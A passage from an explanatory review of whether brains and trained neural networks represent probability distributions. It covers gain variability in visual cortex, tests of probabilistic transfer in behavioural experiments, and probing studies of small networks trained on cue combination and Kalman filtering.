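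Neurons whose gain variability rose more with low contrast also tended to show a larger rise with wide spread (correlation 0.69). This suggests that the brain doesn't use separate groups of neurons to handle the two sources of uncertainty. But the correlation doesn't show that equal uncertainty produces equal responses, because it could occur even if every neuron responded more strongly to one source than to the other.

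The statistical analysis gives some reason to suspect this. Spread accounted for about four times as much of the variation in uncertainty as contrast did, but only about a third as much of the variation in gain variability. If gain variability were simply proportional to uncertainty, these ratios should have been similar. The relationship between the two might be curved, or gain variability might respond to contrast beyond its effect on uncertainty. Hénaff and colleagues describe the invariance as approximate, which seems fair.

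They also propose a mechanism based on *divisive normalization*, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. Noise in that combined activity has a larger effect when the activity is weak, just as adding 1 to a divisor matters more when the divisor is 2 than when it is 20. In this model, low contrast and wide spread both weaken the activity and so increase gain variability. The model requires no explicit calculation of uncertainty. With one parameter fitted to the high-contrast data, it also predicted the increase at low contrast.

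The mechanism revives the problem of indeterminacy, because gain variability might represent weak activity among neighbouring neurons rather than uncertainty. One could test this by covering a grating with a strong, irregular pattern. If the pattern made the orientation harder to judge but increased the neighbours' activity, the model would predict that gain variability should fall, whereas a signal of uncertainty should rise.

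The results for feature specificity are more encouraging. Neurons in V2 respond to visual textures, such as the surface of water, in a way that neurons in V1 do not. Hénaff and colleagues compared images of textures with noise images that had no distinctive texture. Gain variability in V2 was typically higher for the noise images, but V1 showed no such effect. The effect of uncertainty about texture was thus specific to the area that encodes texture.

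Because the monkeys were under anaesthesia, the recordings can't show whether the brain uses gain variability to guide behaviour. A single neuron's gain also changes too slowly for a later brain area to measure its variability in one glance, so the area would have to compare many neurons. In simulations with 250 neurons, the first method estimated the orientation, contrast and spread, and then calculated the gain variability that normally accompanies them. This resembles the alternative that a test of source invariance is supposed to exclude. A second, simpler method compared the responses of neurons that prefer the same orientation. It doesn't require identifying the source of the uncertainty, so it is a better candidate for how a brain might read a source-invariant code.

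### What each kind of evidence establishes

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) separates four kinds of evidence that neural activity represents a feature. It defines three of them using *entropy* (H), which measures how variable something is, and *mutual information* (I), which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In these definitions, s is the feature, r is the neural response and n is some other feature.

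| Dimension | Measure | A high value means that |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | I(s; r) / H(s) | the response reveals the feature |
| Specificity | I(s; r) / H(r) | the feature explains most changes in the response |
| Invariance | 1 − I(n; r given s) / H(r given s) | the other feature has little further effect on the response |

The fourth dimension, *functionality*, is causal and requires that later processes use the response as information about the feature. The best evidence for it comes from experiments that alter neural activity directly. For example, electrically stimulating neurons that prefer a particular direction of motion makes monkeys more likely to report motion in that direction.

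Pohl and colleagues define these measures for features of the environment, but we can apply them to uncertainty in the example with four gratings. If the gratings are equally common, uncertainty has an entropy of 1.5 bits, because half of the gratings have the middle level and a quarter have each of the others. The population with separate neurons for contrast and noise has four equally common patterns of activity, so its entropy is 2 bits. Each pattern corresponds to a single level of uncertainty, so the population's sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0.75. But its invariance to contrast is 0, because B and C both have the middle level of uncertainty and contrast entirely determines which of their two patterns occurs. Uncertainty can therefore be decoded perfectly from a population that has no source invariance.

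The measures also help to assess decision-making experiments with several sources of uncertainty. In one that Walker and colleagues describe, Dekleva and colleagues varied uncertainty about where to reach through both the current cue and previous cues. Bang and colleagues varied the strength of visual motion and its distance from a category boundary. In both experiments, neural activity still tracked uncertainty when either source was held fixed.

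This rules out a neuron that responds to only one of the sources. It does not rule out separate neurons for each source, since changing either source would still change the activity of one of them. Nor does it rule out a single neuron that adds 10 spikes for low contrast and 2 for noise, although such a neuron would respond very differently to B and C. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, these experiments show sensitivity to uncertainty conditional on each source, which is weaker than invariance. (Walker and colleagues had used "specificity" for this kind of control in 2022, and neither use of the word is the same as Lippl and colleagues' feature specificity.)

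Michael and colleagues came closer to testing invariance. Their subjects categorized objects by shape on some trials and by colour on others. The same neural signal followed uncertainty about whichever feature was relevant, so it seems to concern uncertainty about the category, regardless of which feature determines it. Lebreton and colleagues found a signal shared by judgements of the value of paintings, objects and prospects. Such a general signal might help in deciding how confident to be, but it is harder to distinguish from a general reaction to being unsure.

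Claims of invariance also rest on a failure to decode the cause of the uncertainty. Pohl and colleagues point out that a decoder gives only a lower limit on the information in neural activity, because a better decoder might find more. If an experimenter can't decode from a population's activity whether contrast or noise caused the uncertainty, the population may be invariant, or the decoder may be too simple. Any claim of invariance also applies only to the sources of uncertainty included in the experiment.

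A signal could meet all these requirements and still be a heuristic representation of uncertainty. A pedestrian might have neurons that encode only uncertainty about speed, and encode it the same way in fog, rain and darkness, yet use them just to trigger a habit of leaving two extra seconds. That pedestrian would leave the same margin for a bicycle as for a car, although a bicycle would do much less harm.

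## Predicting behaviour on a new task

When the stakes change, the pedestrian can use a posterior over speeds to decide what to do, but the habit of leaving two extra seconds gives no guidance. Lippl and colleagues use this difference to test for *probabilistic transfer*, which means using uncertainty in a new task as probability theory predicts, without training on those levels of uncertainty.

An investigator first observes people doing one task at many levels of uncertainty and fits a generative model to their behaviour. Some model will always fit, so this shows only which prior and likelihood people must have if they represent probabilities. The same people then learn a second task, but only in conditions that leave them almost certain, such as judging cars in clear daylight. Finally, the investigator tests them on the second task in fog and darkness, without letting them learn the right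 responses by trial and error, and compares their behaviour with the model's predictions. The investigator can't adjust the model at this stage, because the first task has fixed the posteriors and people have learned how to use them in the clear conditions.

### Answers that depend on the spread

The best response in the new task must depend on more than the best estimate. Lippl and colleagues recommend two kinds of computation. One is marginalization, which they define broadly enough to include averaging any function over a distribution. The other is a *change of variables*, which turns a distribution over one quantity into a distribution over a function of it.

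Braking distance is a convenient example of marginalization because it grows with the square of a car's speed. Choose units in which a car at speed x needs a distance of x² to stop, and suppose people have learned this relationship in clear air. They now see a car through haze and have a normal posterior over its speed, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. In fog, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 3. To minimize their squared error, they should report the average braking distance, which for a mean μ and standard deviation σ is

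μ² + σ²

The average distance needed is 101 units in haze and 109 in fog. Someone who squares the best estimate will say 100 both times. The average is higher because a car going 3 units faster than expected needs 69 more units of distance, while one going 3 units slower needs only 51 fewer.

For a change of variables, let y = exp(x), where x again has a normal posterior. The probability density of y is the density of x at log y, divided by y. The division is necessary because the exponential function stretches high values over a wider range, so the same probability is spread more thinly there. If we write u for log y, the logarithm of this density is, up to a constant,

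−(u − μ)² / 2σ² − u

Its slope is zero at u = μ − σ², so the most probable value of y is exp(μ − σ²). The average of y is exp(μ + σ²/2), which rises as uncertainty grows, while the most probable value falls. The table gives the values for μ = 2.

| Standard deviation of x | exp(best estimate) | Average of y | Most probable y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 7.43 | 7.32 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 8.37 | 5.75 |

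Lippl and colleagues suggest an experiment of this type in which people learn to predict how long a car will take to travel between two intersections. If the intersections are 100 metres apart and the posterior over speed has a mean of 10 metres per second, plugging in the mean as the best estimate gives 10 seconds whatever the standard deviation. But the most probable travel time under the full posterior is 9.8 seconds if the standard deviation is 1 metre per second, and 8.7 seconds if it is 3.

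The scoring rule matters in such experiments because people who want to minimize their absolute error should report the median, and the median of exp(x) is the exponential of the median of x. They would therefore answer 7.39 at every level of uncertainty, the same answer that someone with only a best guess would give. A failure to respond to uncertainty would count against a probabilistic representation only if the experimenter had made sure that people were aiming for the average or the most probable value.

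Marginalization can also change which answer is most probable. Suppose a car is 60 metres away with probability 0.6 and 40 metres away otherwise, and its speed is independently 10 metres per second with probability 0.6 and 15 otherwise. The most probable distance and speed imply that it will arrive in 6 seconds, but this combination has a probability of only 36%. Two other combinations, 60 metres at 15 and 40 metres at 10, both imply 4 seconds and have a total probability of 48%, so 4 seconds is the most probable arrival time. Lippl and colleagues propose teaching people to predict arrival times in good visibility and then testing them in bad visibility, where they would have to add up the probabilities of such combinations.

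### Why the uncertainty has to vary

Testing people on new speeds while keeping the uncertainty the same would be much less informative. Suppose the standard deviation is always 3. When the mean is 10, someone who squares the best estimate reports 100, and so does someone who correctly averages the function x² − 9. Their answers also match for every other mean, and differ only when the standard deviation changes. If it falls to 1, the first person still reports 100, but the second reports 92.

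Lippl and colleagues make a more general claim, that any response function is the average of some function f over a normal distribution of fixed width. This is false as stated, because such averages are always smooth and a response function can jump, for example from 0 to 1 when the estimate passes 10. Some averages come close to that jump, but if f has to stay between 0 and 1 and the standard deviation is 3, the average needs at least 7.7 units of speed to climb from 10% to 90%. A steeper climb requires an f that goes below 0 or above 1. But an experiment tests only a finite number of speeds, and for any set of responses at those speeds, some f matches them exactly. The claim is therefore nearly right about experiments, unless the experimenter has a reason to restrict f.

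The function f must also be nonlinear. If f is linear, such as 2x + 1, the average of f(x) equals f evaluated at the mean of x, whatever the standard deviation, so marginalization gives the same prediction as a best guess.

How easily a brain could pass the test depends on its neural code. A sampling code makes it easy. If the samples of the car's speed are 7 and 13, a later stage that has learned to square its input will produce 49 and 169, which average 109. A distributed distributional code also makes it easy if the new function is close to a weighted sum of the neurons' tuning curves. For example, if one neuron's rate is the average of x², a later stage that learns in clear air to read out that neuron will be right in fog too.

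For a normal posterior, a population code carries the precision b = 1/σ² and the product a = μ/σ². The average of x² is then (a/b)² + 1/b. A later stage trained in clear air, where 1/b is close to zero, could learn to compute only (a/b)². In fog it would then output 100, leaving out the 1/b term. Networks with population codes can learn to marginalize, but Lippl and colleagues knew of no research on whether this ability transfers to new levels of uncertainty.

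### From opting out to unequal rewards

In another experiment that Lippl and colleagues propose, people see a grating and an arrow, and judge whether the arrow is rotated clockwise or counterclockwise from the stripes. The experimenter varies their uncertainty by lowering the contrast and by adding noise. Correct answers earn a reward, and people who are unsure can opt out for a smaller but certain one. The experimenter then removes the option to opt out and gives a larger reward for correct answers in one direction than in the other. People learn the new rewards with only some of the original gratings, and see the rest again later.

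If a correct answer earns 10 points and opting out earns 7, people should opt out when they are less than 70% sure. In the new task, a correct "clockwise" earns three times as much as a correct "counterclockwise", so they should answer "clockwise" whenever they are more than 25% sure the rotation was clockwise. If all rotations are equally likely beforehand and perception adds Gaussian noise, the model makes the following predictions.

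| Standard deviation of the noise | Opt out if the arrow seems rotated by less than | Answer "clockwise" unless the arrow seems rotated counterclockwise by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 1.0° | 1.3° |
| 6° | 3.1° | 4.0° |

The experimenter estimates the noise from the middle column and teaches the new rewards with the clearer gratings only. With the fainter gratings, people who merely learned to favour "clockwise" by 1.3° will keep doing so. Those who work out expected rewards from a posterior will favour it by 4.0° instead.

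However, a heuristic could also produce this result. Someone might have an internal signal that is three times as strong for the fainter gratings, and lean towards the better-paid answer in proportion to it. To rule this out, an experimenter could also use arrows that are always rotated by exactly 1°, either clockwise or anticlockwise. The correct shift is then proportional to the variance of the noise, so tripling the standard deviation should multiply the shift by nine, whereas the heuristic would still only triple it. This supports Lippl and colleagues' view that each additional function that people transfer correctly strengthens the evidence, and that no single result is decisive.

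### Why combining cues does not discriminate

Many of the best-known results in favour of the Bayesian brain come from studies of how people combine cues, and these might provide a good transfer test. Suppose people know that cars here usually go at 30, and give this knowledge a precision of 1. When they only see a car, sight gives a speed of 31 with a precision of 4, and they estimate 30.8. When they only hear it, sound gives 36 with a precision of 1, and they estimate 33. An investigator who has fitted a model to these two conditions can predict that they will estimate 31.7 when they see and hear the car together for the first time. This is the average of 30, 31 and 36, weighted by their precisions.

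This prediction could turn out to be false, and if it is true, people are using the same weights in all three conditions. But minimizing a sum of penalties gives the same answer:

(s − 30)² + 4(s − 31)² + (s − 36)²

Someone could learn a penalty for departing from each cue and another for departing from the usual speed, then add them up, without any of the penalties representing a probability. Every MAP estimate can be reached in this way, however many tasks the investigator adds. Lippl and colleagues conclude that MAP estimation, the use of priors and cue combination are probabilistic computations, but that none of them can show whether a representation is probabilistic.

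Marginalization is harder to explain without probabilities, because the best estimate alone doesn't determine how much to add to a braking distance. A person without probabilities would need a separate correction for each new function, such as adding σ² for the square or multiplying by exp(σ²/2) for the exponential. Someone could have all these corrections ready before ever needing them, but Lippl and colleagues argue that this would be an extraordinary coincidence. That seems right if the list of functions is long.

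### Experiments on Bayesian transfer

Psychologists were using transfer tests years before this proposal. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argued that near-optimal performance is a necessary but weak criterion, because a learner can achieve it by storing the best response to each combination of prior and likelihood in a look-up table. They proposed testing for *Bayesian transfer* by changing the prior, the likelihood or the rewards. A Bayesian observer can replace one component and keep the others, whereas a learner with a table has to fill in new entries by trial and error. *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* recommends this procedure for making Bayesian models falsifiable, to answer the charge that they are just-so stories.

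Sato and Kording (2014), in *How much to trust the senses*, tested whether people could combine a prior and a likelihood they had never experienced together. According to Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, people first did 400 trials with one prior, either narrow or wide, and both reliable and unreliable cues. The prior then changed, and they did 200 trials with only one kind of cue. Finally, the other kind of cue returned, without feedback. People immediately weighted this cue differently than they had under the old prior.

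This is good evidence against a look-up table. But the prior and the noise were Gaussian and the loss was squared error, so the best response was the mean of a Gaussian posterior, which is also its peak. Someone who minimised a sum of penalties would have done equally well, so Lippl and colleagues count the result as Bayesian transfer but not probabilistic transfer.

Lippl and colleagues give more weight to an experiment in *Implicit knowledge of visual uncertainty guides decisions with asymmetric outcomes* (Whiteley and Sahani, 2008). People judged the relative positions of two gratings, and the two possible answers carried different rewards. Choosing well therefore required knowing how probable each answer was, not just the most probable positions. People came close to the optimal strategy even without immediate feedback to learn it from. A sum of penalties does not explain this so easily.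 But Whiteley and Sahani compared people with an optimal observer, and Lippl and colleagues would prefer predictions from a model fitted to the same people on another task, whose assumptions need not be optimal.

People do not always perform this well when rewards are unequal. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* reports an experiment in which people had to time a response. When the rewards were symmetric around 2,300 milliseconds, their average response came at 2,301. This is little evidence that they accounted for their uncertainty, because the best time to aim for is then the same however variable a person's timing is. When the risk was in responding late, 16 people should have aimed for 2,030 milliseconds on average but responded at 2,146, and earned about 7,690 points instead of the 8,380 expected from the best strategy.

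### A hidden octopus and a coin in a pond

Kiryakova and colleagues looked for Bayesian transfer in a more complicated task. People had to find a hidden octopus on a screen, using eight scattered dots centred on its true position. A white octopus and a black one hid on different sides of the screen, and the position of one varied more than that of the other. In the first three of five 300-trial blocks, the standard deviation of the dots was either 0.6% or 3% of the screen's width. The last two blocks also included a standard deviation of 6%.

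For the octopus that moved around more, whose prior had a standard deviation of 2.5%, an ideal observer would give the dots a weight of 0.85 when their spread was 3% and 0.58 when it was 6%. The 26 participants gave the most scattered dots somewhat less weight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.103). The weight also did not fall with practice over the last two blocks, though it should have if people were filling in a look-up table. In a second experiment, 12 other people learned beforehand that one octopus tended to stay in its area and the other moved quite a bit. They gave the new dots significantly less weight than the familiar ones (p = 0.034), but still far more than the ideal observer would.

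Even people who saw all three spreads from the start relied too heavily on the dots, so the novelty of the last spread can't fully explain the error. A model in which people weight the dots only according to their own imprecision in using them accounts for much of it. People who did this would overlook that the centre of the dots may itself be some distance from the octopus. This is a mistake about the generative model, so it is compatible with probabilistic inference.

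In *Are we really Bayesian?*, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) compared each person with a model fitted to that person's own behaviour, to separate mistaken assumptions from a failure to transfer. Participants had to find a coin in a pond from five splashes. If a person's earlier responses imply that the weight on a new kind of splash should fall from 0.9 to 0.7, and it falls only to 0.8, the person has a *transfer score* of 0.5. A person whose prior is wrong can still score 1, which is perfect transfer.

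In one experiment, people learned two priors, either one after the other or at the same time, and then saw one prior paired with splashes they had previously seen only with the other. In a second experiment, people learned a single prior with two spreads of the splashes, and then saw a third spread, either between the familiar two or beyond them. Lin and colleagues repeated each experiment with a new sample.

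| What was new | Group | Transfer score, original sample | Transfer score, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of prior and splashes | Learned one prior at a time | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Combination of prior and splashes | Learned both priors together | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Spread of the splashes | Between the familiar spreads | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Spread of the splashes | Beyond the familiar spreads | 0.35 | 0.40 |

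(The first two scores in the original sample are means, and the others are medians.) Learning two priors together did not reliably reduce transfer, which is evidence against the idea that the burden of learning both made transfer weak in the octopus task. The difference between the last two rows was statistically significant only in the repeat, which had more participants. A Bayesian model fitted the data better than a linear rule, a rule that ignored the prior or a model based on remembered examples. Lin and colleagues nevertheless doubt that people use a full generative model, because someone with one should do as well outside the familiar range as within it. They suggest that people learn an approximation that works only near the cases they have experienced.

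The score for spreads beyond the familiar range is the hardest to trust. The weight w that a person gives to the splashes implies a prior variance of w/(1 − w) times the variance of the information from the splashes. The typical weights in this group during training were 0.98 and 0.99, which imply prior variances 49 and 99 times as large as that variance, so a tiny error in measuring the weights would greatly change the prediction. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the problem in general terms, took steps to limit it and think it is unlikely to explain their results. The noise in this task was also Gaussian, so adding penalties could have produced even a perfect score.

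Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, asked ten people which of two faces was more familiar and, in a separate task, which of three faces was the odd one out. From each person's answers in each task, they inferred a complicated prior distribution over facial features. These priors varied greatly between people but were similar across the two tasks for the same person. Priors inferred from the familiarity task predicted the odd-one-out choices about as accurately as priors inferred from the odd-one-out task itself.

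Models in which people simply chose the least or the most familiar face as the odd one out predicted their choices less well than the Bayesian model did. In the Bayesian model, two of the three faces are noisy versions of a single face, and calculating the probability of each possible pair means averaging over what that face might be, so the task involves marginalization. But Houlsby and colleagues did not teach people one task at low uncertainty and test them at higher uncertainty. A person who had a map of where familiar faces are concentrated, and who noticed smaller differences between faces in those regions, might make similar choices without treating the map as a probability distribution.

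### Reading the result of a transfer test

The prediction is indefinite if several models fit behaviour on the original task equally well. The cautious pedestrian who expects cars to go at 30 and the even-handed one who expects 31 gave identical estimates in every kind of weather. If both now do a task that rewards them for minimizing squared error, then in thick fog, with a measurement of 32, the first should say 30.4 and the second 31.2. The new task is useful for distinguishing the two pedestrians, but an investigator who could not distinguish them beforehand has to accept either answer as a success. The test therefore becomes easier to pass as the original task leaves more such models open.

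An investigator can also rescue a failed prediction by fitting a richer model to both tasks afterwards. Someone who still favours "clockwise" by only 1.3° with the fainter gratings is behaving as though a correct "clockwise" were worth 1.4 times as much as the alternative, not three times. The investigator could say that the extra reward seemed less attractive when the gratings were hard to see. Transfer doesn't rule out such explanations, and Lippl and colleagues don't claim that it does. They regard needing an increasingly complicated distribution to cover all the tasks as evidence that the representation is heuristic, but this sets no precise point at which to abandon the Bayesian claim. Publishing the model before the new task begins at least makes any repair visible, and the investigator then has to test the repaired model on a third task.

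Failure can also have causes unrelated to how people represent uncertainty. In the timing experiment, people responded too close to the risky side whether the risk came before or after the target. They would do this if they underestimated how variable their own timing was, even if they calculated expected rewards correctly. People may also not have finished learning the prior. Berniker, Voss and Kording (2010), in *Learning Priors for Bayesian Computations in the Nervous System*, found that people quickly learned the average of a new distribution of targets but took longer to learn its variance, which determines how much weight the prior deserves.

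Training people at low uncertainty prevents them from learning the right responses to high uncertainty, but it may also teach them little about the rewards. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2°, tripling the reward for "clockwise" should shift their answers by about 0.13°, so they could ignore the change and lose almost no reward. It would be better to explain the rewards explicitly and check that people respond to them correctly at moderate uncertainty before testing them at higher uncertainty. Lin and colleagues also suggest combining transfer tests with Sohn and Jazayeri's method, in which the same responses remain optimal under a new prior and cost function.

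A person may also represent probabilities in one domain and not in another. Lin and colleagues note that earlier studies found successful transfer when the cues were ones people had known all their lives, such as contrast, or had already met during the experiment. Perhaps the visual system has a posterior that takes account of contrast, while people handle scattered dots with rules they learn during the task. If so, a person's failure to find the octopus would be no evidence of how they judge the speed of a car in fog, and judging the speed correctly would not show that the brain as a whole is Bayesian.

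Success on a behavioural test also does not show where in the system the posterior is. Lippl and colleagues would consider a source-invariant population of neurons the first candidate, since other populations might only pass on their inputs.

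## Whether trained networks encode posteriors or recode their inputs

Artificial networks are easier to examine than brains because researchers can record every unit, know the exact input, and often calculate the correct posterior for that input. In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) tested whether small networks learn to encode posteriors without being trained to do so. They trained the networks on nine tasks from research on human and animal perception. After each trial, the training procedure adjusted the connections to reduce the difference between the network's answer and the correct one, without ever supplying a probability.

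In the cue combination task, two populations of simulated neurons respond to the same quantity, such as the speed of a car, with one population for sight and one for hearing. Each neuron fires most at its preferred speed. Its spike count varies randomly from trial to trial, following a Poisson distribution. A *gain* sets how many spikes the whole population tends to produce, and a higher gain makes the cue more reliable.

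Suppose the tuning curves are Gaussian with a variance of 16, the preferred speeds are evenly spaced, and all speeds are equally probable beforehand. The posterior mean is the average preferred speed over all the spikes, and the posterior variance is 16 divided by the number of spikes.

| Source of the spikes | Spikes | Sum of their preferred speeds | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
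| Sight: 2 from a neuron preferring 28, 6 from one preferring 32 | 8 | 248 | 31 | 2 |
| Hearing: 1 from a neuron preferring 34, 1 from one preferring 38 | 2 | 72 | 36 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 320 | 32 | 1.6 |

Someone who estimated each speed correctly but gave the two cues equal weight would answer 33.5. The trained networks did much better than models that weight the cues equally, and came close to the optimum. One network was trained on only 50 examples, all with equal gains in the two populations. It still adjusted the weight it gave each cue correctly when the ratio of the gains varied over a 25-fold range, with an error 10.9% above the optimum.

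This looks like a sign that the network keeps track of reliability, but the last row of the table shows how little is necessary. An unreliable population produces few spikes, so averaging over all the spikes gives it a low weight automatically. The resulting estimate, 32, does not reveal whether it came from ten spikes or a thousand. (When spikes are scarce and the range of speeds is limited, as in most of Orhan and Ma's simulations, the optimal rule is more complicated.)

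Orhan and Ma therefore tested separately for the posterior's width. They froze the connections of a trained network's hidden layer, the layer between input and output. They then added a third population of input neurons and trained the rest of the enlarged network to combine all three cues. Information about the first two cues could reach the output only through the frozen layer.

If that layer had kept only the best estimate, the enlarged network would have failed. Suppose the best estimate is 32 from the first two cues and 38 from the third, which produced ten spikes. The correct answer is 35 if the first two cues produced ten spikes between them, but 36 if they produced only five. The enlarged network came close to the optimum, so the frozen layer must have preserved most of the information about the width.

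The same was true of a layer from a *coordinate transformation* task, in which the network adds an object's position relative to the eye to the eye's position in the head. The best answer is the sum of the two estimates, however reliable each is, so training did not require the network to use information about reliability. Orhan and Ma concluded that probabilistic inference "emerges naturally" in generic networks.

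### What a copy of the input can do

If the trained hidden layer is replaced with one that only copies the input spikes, the copying layer passes the test even though it infers nothing. The rest of the enlarged network receives the spikes of all three populations and has to learn to combine three cues from raw input, which is a slightly larger version of the task that ordinary networks already learn.

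This works for any task, because anyone who has the observation and knows the generative model can calculate the posterior, as with the roadside sign. So success with a third cue rules out a layer that holds only a best guess, but it doesn't show whether the layer holds a posterior or leaves the whole inference to later stages. Decoding a posterior from the layer doesn't show this either (the readout fallacy again).

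Orhan and Ma expected the posterior's width and shape to be decodable from hidden layers in general, because even a modest number of random combinations of the inputs preserves most of their information. In some networks, they trained only the output connections and left the connections into the hidden layer at random values. These networks had more than twice the optimal error in the cue combination task. Training the hidden layer evidently put information into a form that a simple output unit could use.

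How hidden activity varied with uncertainty depended on the output unit. In tasks such as coordinate transformation, stronger inputs activated fewer hidden units but made those units more active, so low uncertainty went with sparse activity. In one network, the correlation between sparsity and input strength was 0.81. When Orhan and Ma used an output stage that divided by the layer's total activity, uncertainty was reflected in the average activity instead. Only input strength changed the reliability of the cues in this analysis, so the analysis could not distinguish a signal of uncertainty from a signal of input strength.

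### Requiring the network to forget

Kalburge and Lengyel propose a stricter test, which compares a layer's responses to different inputs that give the same posterior. The ten spikes in the last row of the table came from neurons with four different preferred speeds. Ten spikes from neurons that all prefer 32 would give the same two totals, 10 and 320, and therefore the same posterior. A layer that represents only the posterior should respond identically to both patterns, whereas one that copies its input responds differently to each.

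A representation is *sufficient* if it keeps all the information needed for the posterior, and *minimal* if it keeps nothing else about the input. The two totals are both, and the full list of spike counts is sufficient but not minimal. Kalburge and Lengyel call their method the *functional information bottleneck*, after an older technique in information theory for compressing a signal while preserving what it reveals about something else. They measure both properties with probes:

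- A *posterior probe* receives the activity of the hidden layer and tries to reproduce the correct posterior. Its loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. A low loss indicates sufficiency.
- An *input probe* receives the same activity and tries to reconstruct the original input. In this case, a high loss is the desired result, since it indicates that the layer has discarded detail.

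A network has a *strong* probabilistic representation if its hidden layer as a whole passes both tests. In a *weak* one, the layer can also contain other information, as long as the posterior is available in a linear subspace, meaning a set of weighted sums of the units' activities. A later stage that read only those sums would receive only the posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel test for this by comparing a linear posterior probe with a nonlinear one.

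Losses of different probes do not share a natural scale. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a speech model in which a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these figures don't show which feature has more influence on the model's activity. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore compare each network with two artificial benchmarks. The first is a copying network, which shows what the probes find when nothing has been compressed. For the second, they calculated the exact posterior on each trial and worked backwards to the activity that would represent it in a linear population code. This benchmark shows what the probes find when only the posterior remains.

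### Networks, tasks and results

For cue combination and coordinate transformation, Kalburge and Lengyel closely followed Orhan and Ma's design. Each network had two input populations of 50 Poisson neurons, one hidden layer of 200 units, and a single output unit that computed a weighted sum. The gains took five values from 0.25 to 1.25. According to *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), an earlier version of the work, some networks trained on every combination of gains. Others trained only on gains of 0.25 and 1.25 and had to interpolate, or only on 0.25 and 0.5 and had to extrapolate to higher gains.

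Combining cues in the example above means adding up spikes, so the precisions add, whereas in a coordinate transformation the variances add. If the eight spikes concerned the object's position relative to the eye and the two concerned the eye's position, the sum of the two positions would have a variance of 16/8 + 16/2 = 10. No weighted sum of the spike counts gives this variance for all inputs, so a posterior is harder to read from the raw input than it is in cue combination.

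The third task was to track a changing quantity as a Kalman filter does. This network was recurrent, so its 13 hidden units received their own earlier activity as well as each new measurement. A Kalman filter does not keep the individual measurements. For example, the filter described earlier reached the state (34, 2) from a mean of 30 and a measurement of 38, but it would have reached the same state from a mean of 32 and a measurement of 36. The copying benchmark for this task instead stored the last 13 measurements, which is enough to calculate the full filter's estimate almost perfectly. Input probes tested whether the latest measurement and those from 1, 2, 4 and 7 steps before could be recovered.

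The networks gave nearly optimal answers in all three tasks and did only slightly worse when they had to extrapolate. Their hidden layers were much less like the population-code benchmark.

| Task | Could a nonlinear probe decode the posterior? | How much of the input remained? | Could a linear probe decode the posterior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | Yes, except after training for extrapolation | About as much as in a copy | Yes, but it also could from a copy |
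| Coordinate transformation | Fairly well | About as much as in a copy | Better than from a copy, worse than from the population code |
| Kalman filtering | Worse than from either benchmark | Less than in a copy for older measurements, but more than in a Kalman filter | Little sign of it |

The exception in the first row is informative. Early in training for extrapolation, the posterior was easy to decode. The layer then began to lose information about its input, but what it lost included the uncertainty. It ended up resembling an observer who always finds the right mean and attaches the same width to every posterior. (The reference line for this observer may be slightly misplaced. For posteriors with variances of 2 and 8, Kalburge and Lengyel's formula sets the fixed variance at 3.2, but the divergence that their probes minimize is lowest at the average, 5.)

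*Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* also varied the size of the random initial weights, because networks that start with small weights usually learn more structured representations. Some of these networks compressed their inputs early in training on the coordinate transformation task, but soon lost this compression as the posterior became easier to decode. None compressed its inputs nearly as much as the population code did.

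In the coordinate transformation task, the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes was not significantly smaller after training than before it. Whatever made the posterior easier to read than in a copy was already present in a layer with random connections, so learning the task did not create it. The advantage over a copy therefore does not support a weak probabilistic representation.

### Why these networks had no reason to forget

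The hidden layer in the cue combination task could have been minimal. Each of its 200 units could have responded only to a mixture of a few totals, such as the number of spikes and the sum of their preferred speeds, and the output unit could still have computed a good estimate. Training did not produce such a layer because the squared error is the same whether or not the layer also records which neurons fired.

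Kalburge and Lengyel tried to put pressure on the networks by shrinking the layer that combines cues from 200 units down to 6. Performance fell considerably, and the networks lost information about uncertainty. They argue that a network with a probabilistic representation should perform well until it has fewer units than the posterior has parameters. This seems too strict, because the output unit can only add, so the hidden units must also do the division. Approximating 320/10, and the quotient for every other possible pair of totals, takes more units than storing the two totals. Some decline was therefore likely whatever the layer represented. The loss of information about uncertainty is still significant, though again it is what the training rewarded, since only the posterior mean matters for squared error.

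The recurrent network's failure is more surprising because tracking a quantity over time seems to require the posterior's width. Orhan and Ma had argued that it does, because a filter needs the uncertainty of its current estimate to weight the next measurement correctly. Yet in Kalburge and Lengyel's networks, the posterior became harder to decode during training, and a layer of only 5 units encoded uncertainty no better than the copying benchmark did.

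A difference between the two tasks may explain part of this. Orhan and Ma drew a new gain at every time step, whereas the nuisance variable in Kalburge and Lengyel's task stayed the same throughout a sequence. When the noise is constant, a filter's variance soon settles at a fixed value. In the earlier example of a car's speed, that value is about 1.56, and the filter then moves its estimate 39% of the way towards each new measurement. A network can learn to do this without storing any variance. The explanation is incomplete, because the network would still need to adjust the percentage between sequences. A task in which the reliability changed at every step would better test whether networks can track without a posterior.

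Kalburge and Lengyel conclude that networks trained on non-probabilistic objectives do not *generally* develop probabilistic representations. Their evidence supports this for small networks, simulated inputs and squared error. They did not vary the loss function or the number of hidden layers, add noise to the hidden units, or test transformers or natural images. They say most of these might make a difference.

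### Whether a posterior has to be minimal

The argument for requiring minimality is that one can decode a posterior even from the retina, so decodability alone is too weak a test of whether a system represents one. A system that has converted its input into a posterior has done some of the inference, and discarding irrelevant detail is evidence that it has done so. Minimality also implies source invariance, because if a layer holds only the posterior over a car's speed, one cannot tell from that layer whether fog or darkness made the posterior wide.

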